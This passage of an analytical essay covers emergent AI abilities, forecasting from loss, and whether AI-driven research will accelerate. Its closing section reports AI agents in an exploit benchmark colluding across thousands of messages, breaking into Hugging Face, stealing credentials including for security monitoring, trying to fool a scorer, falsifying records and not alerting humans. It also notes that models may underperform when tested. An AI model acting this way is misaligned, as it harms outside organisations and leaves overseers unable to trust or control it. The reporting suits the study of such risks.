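Jason Wei, Yi Tay, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero while their training compute grew by several powers of ten, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during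 training) scored much higher. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump only at 68 billion parameters, so even someone who had seen GPT-3's jump could not have used it to predict the size at which LaMDA would improve.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives a model no credit for getting three digits out of four right. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the jump turned into steady improvement. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks by choosing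 a harsh enough scoring method.

A little arithmetic explains how this happens. If a task needs *n* correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability *p* regardless of the others, then

chance of success = *p*^*n*.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
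| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a quarter between the first and third rows, while success on the ten-step task rises more than eightfold. On the 100-step task, raising accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 has no visible effect, but the next two improvements take the model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

The same gap between partial and complete success appears in SWE-CoWork, a recent programming benchmark that simulates work in a company. The best coding agents pass nearly two thirds of its individual checks but fully solve only 8 of 101 tasks, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If each task had six independent checks, agents that passed two thirds of the checks would complete about 9% of tasks, close to the actual result, and agents that passed 90% would complete about 53%. Real checks aren't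 independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a low score for finished tasks can be a poor guide to how soon agents will finish most of them.

### When only complete success matters

Schaeffer and colleagues explain many of the jumps well, but their explanation is less reassuring when the task itself is all-or-nothing. An intruder who gets past nine of ten defences has not reached the data, one false step invalidates a proof, and a bad decision early in a research project can waste months of good work. For tasks like these, an all-or-nothing score measures what people care about, so a jump in the score is a real jump in what the model can accomplish.

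Partial scores could still give early warning. If developers knew that an intrusion took 100 steps and could measure a model's accuracy on each, they could estimate when the model would begin to succeed. But small errors would change the estimate a lot. For example, if they expect the next model to get between 98% and 99.5% of steps right, the implied chance of completing all 100 is between 13% and 61%.

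Developers also rarely know the steps in advance, because a capable agent may find a shorter route than the one its testers expected. An agent that corrects its own mistakes can do far better than the formula predicts. And an attacker may need to succeed only once, so a model can become dangerous well before it becomes reliable. If each attempt has about an 11% chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 68% chance of at least one success.

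### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion adjustable numbers on the same kind of data and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit.

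This makes loss a better guide than size, since a small model trained for longer can reach the same threshold as a large one. But Du and colleagues found the threshold by testing models on both sides of it. A developer whose best model has not yet reached the next threshold has no models beyond it to test, and different abilities may have different thresholds.

OpenAI's chief scientist made a similar argument about frontier models in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI techniques as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from prediction itself, and presents progress in prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the essay as saying that each fall in OpenAI's loss brought new skills. The table below follows KIberblick's account, with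 the perplexities calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Usable chains of thought |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Major results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

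The last row is a forecast. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in that range, in the wording of overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). But he doesn't know what they will be, and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them today. The table's numbers can't be compared with the 2.2 that Du and colleagues found, which was measured on different text.

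The forecast rests on only a few past cases, and there is good reason to doubt that models with the same loss will always have the same abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so nobody could have predicted o3's abilities from GPT-4o's loss.

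Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect in reasoning models that anyone can download. When he held loss constant, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. He isn't sure this holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, a model that reaches a loss of 0.76 in 2027 will be more capable than one that reached it in 2026, and any list of abilities by loss will gradually go out of date.

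Another difficulty is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. On OpenAI's sample of code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 is half of the remaining possible improvement if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this too. Close to the minimum, small improvements in loss could correspond to large gains in ability.

Despite these doubts, the fitted rates can be used to estimate roughly how much time there may be to prepare. At the rate that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's models since February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in a little over six. At the earlier rate, the same declines would have taken 2.7 and 3.6 years. The recent rate may not last, since part of it could be OpenAI recovering from a stall. But if it does last, and Pachocki is right about the threshold, developers would have months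 instead of years to design new tests and safeguards.

### The sudden advance in mathematics

Mathematics in 2026 is the best recent example of an ability that arrived abruptly. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI's model solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. It made progress on roughly one in eleven of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted. The solved problems include 90 of the 500 that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. Complete computer-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the results.

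Brute force doesn't explain this. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching.

Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens writes that he had thought proving a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a technique from his own work in the solutions to two problems he thought could not be further apart.

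Some of the abruptness came from OpenAI releasing hundreds of papers on one day, which made months of progress look like a single event. There had also been a public sign of what was coming when an earlier OpenAI model solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem, about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. But the change seems to have been fast inside the company too. Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

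This is probably partly because the chance of an error compounds with each step. One wrong step is usually enough to make a long proof fail, so a model could have been getting steadily better at each step for years while completing almost no important proofs. The special cases that OpenAI's model solved are a form of partial credit, and someone who had tracked similar results in earlier models might have had more warning.

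Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, said of OpenAI's loss chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would fall where on it, as quoted by Mowshowitz. A single successful forecast would refute him, and it's hard to prove that none exists. His claim is only about where on the chart each ability would appear. Many people expected AI to become very good at mathematics eventually, because a computer can check many of the answers, which makes the subject well suited to reinforcement learning, but they did not predict that this would happen at 0.76 on the chart rather than at 0.85 or 0.60.

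OpenAI was not aiming for this advance. A month before the release, Pachocki wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematical research by focusing on it more, but was not prioritizing this because automated AI research and alignment seemed more urgent. The ability that shook mathematics was therefore largely a by-product of general training. Pachocki also wrote that as AI overtakes people in more respects, it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

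This surprise did little immediate harm. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, though he thought people who understood the ideas would eventually find some. A similar jump in the ability to break into computers would be much more dangerous. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December are a step in that direction. The companies' original timetables for replacing their older cryptography suggest they had not expected such findings so soon.

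### How well forecasting methods work

Researchers have tried to use smaller models to predict a larger model's test scores as well as its loss. In a common method, they first use small training runs to predict the larger model's loss on the text of a particular test, then convert that loss into a predicted score using the relationship between loss and score in the small models.

One group used a series of small models to predict the test scores of two larger ones, which had 7 and 13 billion adjustable numbers. The small models took about 1% as much compute as the larger ones. On four of eight tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the true scores. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. These results are useful to a developer choosing between training recipes, but both of the larger models were still far smaller than frontier models, and the tests were well-known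 ones on which the small models already had informative scores.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from the usual loss because they depend partly on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers, which that loss doesn't measure. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. It will choose correctly if its favourite wrong answer has a probability of 0.25, and incorrectly if that wrong answer has 0.4. To predict the score, a researcher also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong answers change. Averages over many tests are easier to predict because individual surprises partly cancel out, but that doesn't make a particular dangerous ability easier to predict.

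*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reviewed earlier results and found that a simple formula closely linked loss to test scores in only 39% of cases. In the others, scores jumped, fluctuated without a clear trend or got worse as loss improved. Small changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on different text, could also change the pattern. So these methods work well for some tests, but a developer may not know beforehand which ones.

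Agents' performance is even harder to forecast, because it depends on their tools, their instructions and how long they run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting agents' benchmark scores by checking how well each would have predicted past models' scores. Some methods predict a score directly from a model's compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, and then use it to predict the benchmark score.

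In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a method of the second type to forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked set of programming tasks, by the beginning of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved about 81%. This was a good forecast, especially since agents solved well under three quarters of the tasks when it was made, but scores on this benchmark had already been rising steadily for a year.

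An earlier forecast was badly wrong, even though the test was just as well defined. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest in which skilled forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022 and about half by 2025. The best model solved 50% by June 2022, about three years earlier than they had predicted.

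### Not knowing which ability and not knowing when

The timing surprised Steinhardt's forecasters. Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70 window has the opposite problem, because it indicates roughly when something will happen but not what. The difference matters for safety because developers can only write tests for abilities someone has thought of. A developer who fears a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, can test each new model for it. Even if the ability appears at an unexpected time, the test can still detect it before the company releases the model.

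All the forecasting methods above need a benchmark to predict, so they can help only with timing. Developers' lists of dangerous abilities come from expert judgement. These lists have been fairly good so far, as companies were already testing for cyberattacks and automated research years before models became strong at either. The specific form an ability takes has been harder to anticipate, as the cryptographic findings suggest, and that form often determines who needs to prepare.

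When progress is faster, the same error in doublings puts a forecast off by fewer months, but developers also have less time to respond. Suppose a forecaster expects an ability to arrive when agents can complete eight-hour tasks, but it arrives when they can complete two-hour tasks, which is two doublings early. When time horizons doubled every seven months, the ability would have arrived 14 months early. At 3.6 months per doubling, the current rate that KIberblick reports from METR's November update, it arrives only about seven months early. For an ability nobody had listed, there is no forecast to correct, and the only remedy is to study the model for longer.

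Developers can do some of that study during training. Loss falls gradually within a single run, so a model heading for a loss of 0.70 first passes through 0.75 and 0.72. A company could pause at those points and give experts time to explore the unfinished model, looking for partial successes as well as complete ones. This would probably catch some thresholds early. But it would miss abilities that appear only after reinforcement learning, as much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o did, and a model that detects it is being tested may perform below its full ability. It is also hard to know when to stop exploring, because users may find an ability in the second month that experts missed in the first.

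## Will the acceleration continue?

People will have less time to study each new model if the faster pace of 2026 lasts. Developers who expect it to last argue that better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI. But this feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Each further improvement then takes more work, which could cancel out the help from AI.

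### When feedback makes growth speed up

Economists compare these two effects with a formula for the growth rate of a technology. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, measured by how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into raising it. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* / *A*^*b*

Here *k* is a constant, *a* sets how much faster progress goes when effort increases, and *b* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and research effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles. A company would have to double its effort each time to keep the growth rate constant.

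Until recently, companies increased their effort by hiring people and buying chips. If AI instead did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of the technology would let those chips do twice as much research. *R* would then be proportional to *A*, and the growth rate would be proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*). Growth would speed up if *a* is greater than *b* and slow down if *a* is smaller. The table shows how many months each doubling of the technology takes if *a* is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

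| Doubling | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Third | 7.9 | 12 | 18.2 |
| Fourth | 6.4 | 12 | 22.4 |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| All five | 41 | 60 | 95 |

When *b* is 0.7, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a little over five years, which is impossible, so some limit outside the formula would have to prevent it. When *b* is 1.3, AI still does all the research and the technology still improves 32-fold, but progress keeps slowing. In this model, an intelligence explosion follows only if *a* is greater than *b*, whereas I. J. Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

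### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress is in a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning it would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips.

Nobody can observe *a* and *b* directly, but their ratio can be inferred from past growth. If the technology has grown at a steady rate, rising effort has just offset new ideas getting harder to find, and *a*/*b* equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Each year, the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen to about a third of the previous year's level, while staff and experimental compute at the leading companies have roughly tripled. The ratio is therefore about 1, near the border between growth that speeds up and growth that fades.

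Estimates of how fast the technology improves range from 2.5 times a year for pretraining alone to 10 times a year for all methods together. With effort tripling each year, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also need to know how much research effort rises when models improve. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the technology adds about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15% for effort to roughly double as well. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. If Anthropic's researchers had since become four times as productive, as they reported in March, each point would have raised research effort by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration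 was not yet self-sustaining, although the feedback seemed to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If the technology improves tenfold a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7% a point, so 9% is enough. But researchers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. With Kwa's figure of 2.5 times instead of 4, each point is worth only about 6%, which is below both thresholds. The 9% is an average over a period that began with models that helped very little, so the latest points were probably worth more than the early ones.

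In July, METR (2026) published a note by two researchers who co-wrote the paper, in which they call these estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much improvements in models speed up the discovery of better methods. They found several reasons an acceleration might not last but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

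METR's November estimate, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled and that AI was now the main cause, suggests stronger feedback. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to produce that doubling. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so better methods must account for the whole increase. If methods used to account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, they must now be improving about 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work about 6 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough final estimate to 10 times. She means that each researcher does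 ten days of work in a day, which is much more useful than having a team of ten.

This fits the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported, but it is four times Kwa's estimate from July. Either AI became far more useful within a few months, or something else caused part of the doubling. Cotra writes that if the speed-up is real and keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

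### The work that stays slow

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI made 90% of AI research ten times faster, the whole process would run about 5.3 times as fast (1/(0.1 + 0.09)), and the remaining tenth of the work would take up more than half the time. Making the 90% a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only to 9.2, and the speed-up could not exceed 10 unless the rest of the work also got faster.

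Anthropic has already hit this limit in code review. Its employees also produce many more ideas and tools with Claude than the company can pursue. Anthropic thinks finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

A company can get past the review bottleneck by building better checking tools or by checking less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the oversight a company can carry out from the oversight it actually carries out, which may be lower because of cost or negligence. A forecaster who expects human review to slow AI down is therefore assuming that companies will keep doing it under competitive pressure.

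The need for human research judgement is harder to remove. Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce this judgement in AI, but expects progress to compound even if they can't, because each person can direct much more work. Amdahl's law limits how much this can speed up research. If choosing a direction is 5% of the work and stays at human speed, research can become at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous one-time gain, but research would not keep accelerating beyond it.

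AI's research judgement shows some signs of improving. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one, but researchers do it often.

The parts of AI development that AI can't improve limit the total gain, much as in Amdahl's law. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Some methods also have a limit of their own. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think "growth spurts" are likely, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and then progress slows until AI can help with the rest.

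### Compute, chips and power

Experiments take up much of an AI company's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments and to models it never released. If researchers get ten times faster but their experiments don't, the researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results or run experiments too small to be informative.

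How serious this is depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to find out from how companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the same chips will run fewer of them each year.

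Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that because of this bottleneck, METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute. Suppose AI quadruples the work researchers do and the company also quadruples their compute. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra work multiplies progress by 4^0.55, or 2.1, and the extra compute by 4^0.45, or 1.9. When Tadepalli counts the added compute separately, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not in compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration can continue only as long as Anthropic keeps getting chips at an unusually high rate.

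The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The compute used to train notable models has grown even faster, by four to five times a year since 2010. If both rates continued, the share of the world's capacity used by each new training run would rise by about a third every year, so training runs will eventually have to grow more slowly. Anthropic lists chip factories, electricity grids and the connections between chips as possible limits. Political resistance is another. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, according to figures from *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

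Better methods may also require more compute to bring any benefit. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in pretraining methods had raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better methods would help only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. Once they reached that limit, automated researchers would have to wait for more chips before their further discoveries could be used. But researchers may have found mostly methods that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

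Better models also earn money that pays for more chips, which creates a second, slower feedback loop. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. The combined rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sped up, because OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten, which makes Anthropic a larger part of the total.

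### What METR found at Anthropic

METR looked for such bottlenecks during its eleven weeks at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

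This is the best evidence anyone outside the companies has, and it counts against the view that a shortage of compute or judgement is about to stop the acceleration. But it covers only one company and one year. Shortages of power or chips could take more than a year to appear, and a bottleneck in judgement might not show while AI still has plenty of well-specified problems to work on.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

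In its June report, Anthropic described three possible futures, which differ mainly in which bottlenecks hold.

In the first scenario, progress stalls. The exponential trends turn out to be S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, either because good judgement needs a new idea on the scale of the Transformer or because chips and power run short. A sudden loss of chip supply could have the same effect. Anthropic still expects large changes as businesses learn to use existing models, but governments would have more time to adapt than in the other scenarios.

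Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and growth has not slowed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because growth on a standard S-curve slows only in proportion to how far the technology has come toward its ceiling. A tenth of the way there, the technology still grows at 90% of its original rate, and a drop that small would be hard to see in researchers' noisy measurements.

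Anthropic thinks the world is probably heading into the second scenario, in which AI does most of the development work while people set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, and would keep becoming more efficient. Its speed would depend on the work people still had to do.

In the third future, AI systems design and build their own successors, while people mostly oversee and verify the work. Progress then depends entirely on how much compute the systems have and how quickly they find ways to use it better. The human bottlenecks are gone but the compute bottleneck remains, so whether progress explodes or merely continues depends on *a* and *b*. Anthropic is least certain about what would happen to alignment in this future.

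### Forecasts and the assumptions behind them

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down a lot. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers with no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

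The group's forecasts had already been getting shorter, but much more slowly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change in November. The group calculated from it that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even under the group's most aggressive August forecast, the chance of that happening by November was less than 4%.

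They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive using several methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. One method extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line and reaches the milestone by the end of 2027, without assuming any further acceleration. Most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so an error in those would shift several answers together, which makes their agreement less reassuring than it looks. If METR's industry-wide estimate is closer to the truth, AI's own contribution is only about 1.3 times. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times this year, so that figure would need little explanation.

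The group's earlier predictions were somewhat too fast overall. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised the figure to about 75% in July. They also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow.

Others at METR and Anthropic had given later dates before the November report. In February, Kwa's simpler version of the AI Futures model, included in METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research by about 2032. In May, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028.

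Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel changed position in November, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the sudden progress in mathematics. That progress supports the prediction about AI research better than the one about every field, because a computer can check results in mathematics and much of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to tasks with checkable results is more likely in the near term than one that reaches all kinds of work.

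The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation much later. In a debate on November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. Erdil's earlier work with colleagues emphasised shortages of compute and good training data, which faster researchers alone can't remove. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. AI Futures estimates range from 35% to 65% for a similar outcome a year sooner. The two sides therefore disagree less about the next few years than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest.

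Forecasters disagree mainly about whether the share of research that AI can't yet do will keep shrinking at its recent rate. If it does, the limit that Amdahl's law places on the speedup will keep rising, and 2027 or 2028 is a reasonable forecast for full automation. If some part of research stays slow because it needs compute, real-world data or human judgement, full automation could be many years away even if AI automates nearly everything else.

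### What 2027 could settle

The clearest test is whether progress speeds up again in 2027. If better AI is strongly speeding up AI research, Anthropic's pace should rise well past twice its old rate without a matching increase in compute. If the pace stays near twice the old rate, AI's growing help is only offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A fall back towards the old rate would suggest that the 2026 speedup was temporary. Similar results from other companies would be more convincing than Anthropic's alone, since its acceleration may partly reflect a late start on reinforcement learning.

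Judgement needs a separate test, and Anthropic could provide one by repeating its comparison of Claude's suggestions with its researchers' good decisions. Claude's suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A rise towards 50% would strongly support the AI Futures Project's view. If the figure barely moved while coding and mathematics scores kept climbing, Erdil's view would look more plausible.

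Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many human researchers AI companies employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how much of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. A company close to replacing its researchers should have little reason to hire many more, so continued rapid hiring would suggest that people still do something AI can't. To find out whether compute is the bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the researchers would help very little, even a large increase in AI labour will soon be limited by the compute available for experiments.

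Outsiders can't run most of these tests without the companies' data. OpenAI disclosed in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues could not find figures for how much any company spends on this. A deliberate slowdown would also complicate the tests, because the AI Futures forecasts apply only if no such slowdown happens.

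## How current models behave when they act on their own

Faster progress would be less worrying if people could trust models to behave well unsupervised. In 2026, AI developers learned a lot about this by accident, when AI agents they were testing broke into real organisations' computers. They have since measured how often newer models misbehave, and some of those rates have fallen steeply.

### The attack on Hugging Face

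The most serious incident began in early July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well models can attack software. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' models have, to find out the most its models could do.

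ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in its tasks can't be attacked in the intended way, an accident of how they built the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident were among those 198.

The agents rarely gave up, and many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another, and between July 8 and 13 about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some became coordinators and handed out work. Others agreed to ruin their own chances of passing to gather information for what they called the "collective".

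About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

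In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been after the test's solutions. Outside investigators later concluded that most of them attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer, which they believed would read their records and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. These agents had worked out the flags within hours, and OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have submitted its flag and passed without the attack.

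### How long it took OpenAI to notice

OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent posting messages and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Security staff repaired it without realizing that agents had been using it to communicate, and the tests soon resumed.

Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19, after the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. OpenAI staff connected the two events on July 20, and the company announced its involvement the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay of about a week among the report's main findings.

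### The limits the agents kept

Some agents refused to take part. One looked at the messages, called the activity "clearly unethical" and left. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when a different agent vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

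These limits seldom changed what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already exchanging messages before the attack quickly joined it. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

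About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents rarely showed any interest in deceiving people. This is mildly reassuring about their motives, but false entries still make it harder to reconstruct an incident from such records, because they mislead human readers as well as scorers.

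For this work, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, reading agents' raw reasoning. There was far too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it, even though Sol agents had carried out roughly 5% of the activity and an internal research model the rest. METR says it can't rule out that Sol misled it. OpenAI also set the scope, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Predicting what future models will do would require answers to both questions.

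### OpenAI's explanation

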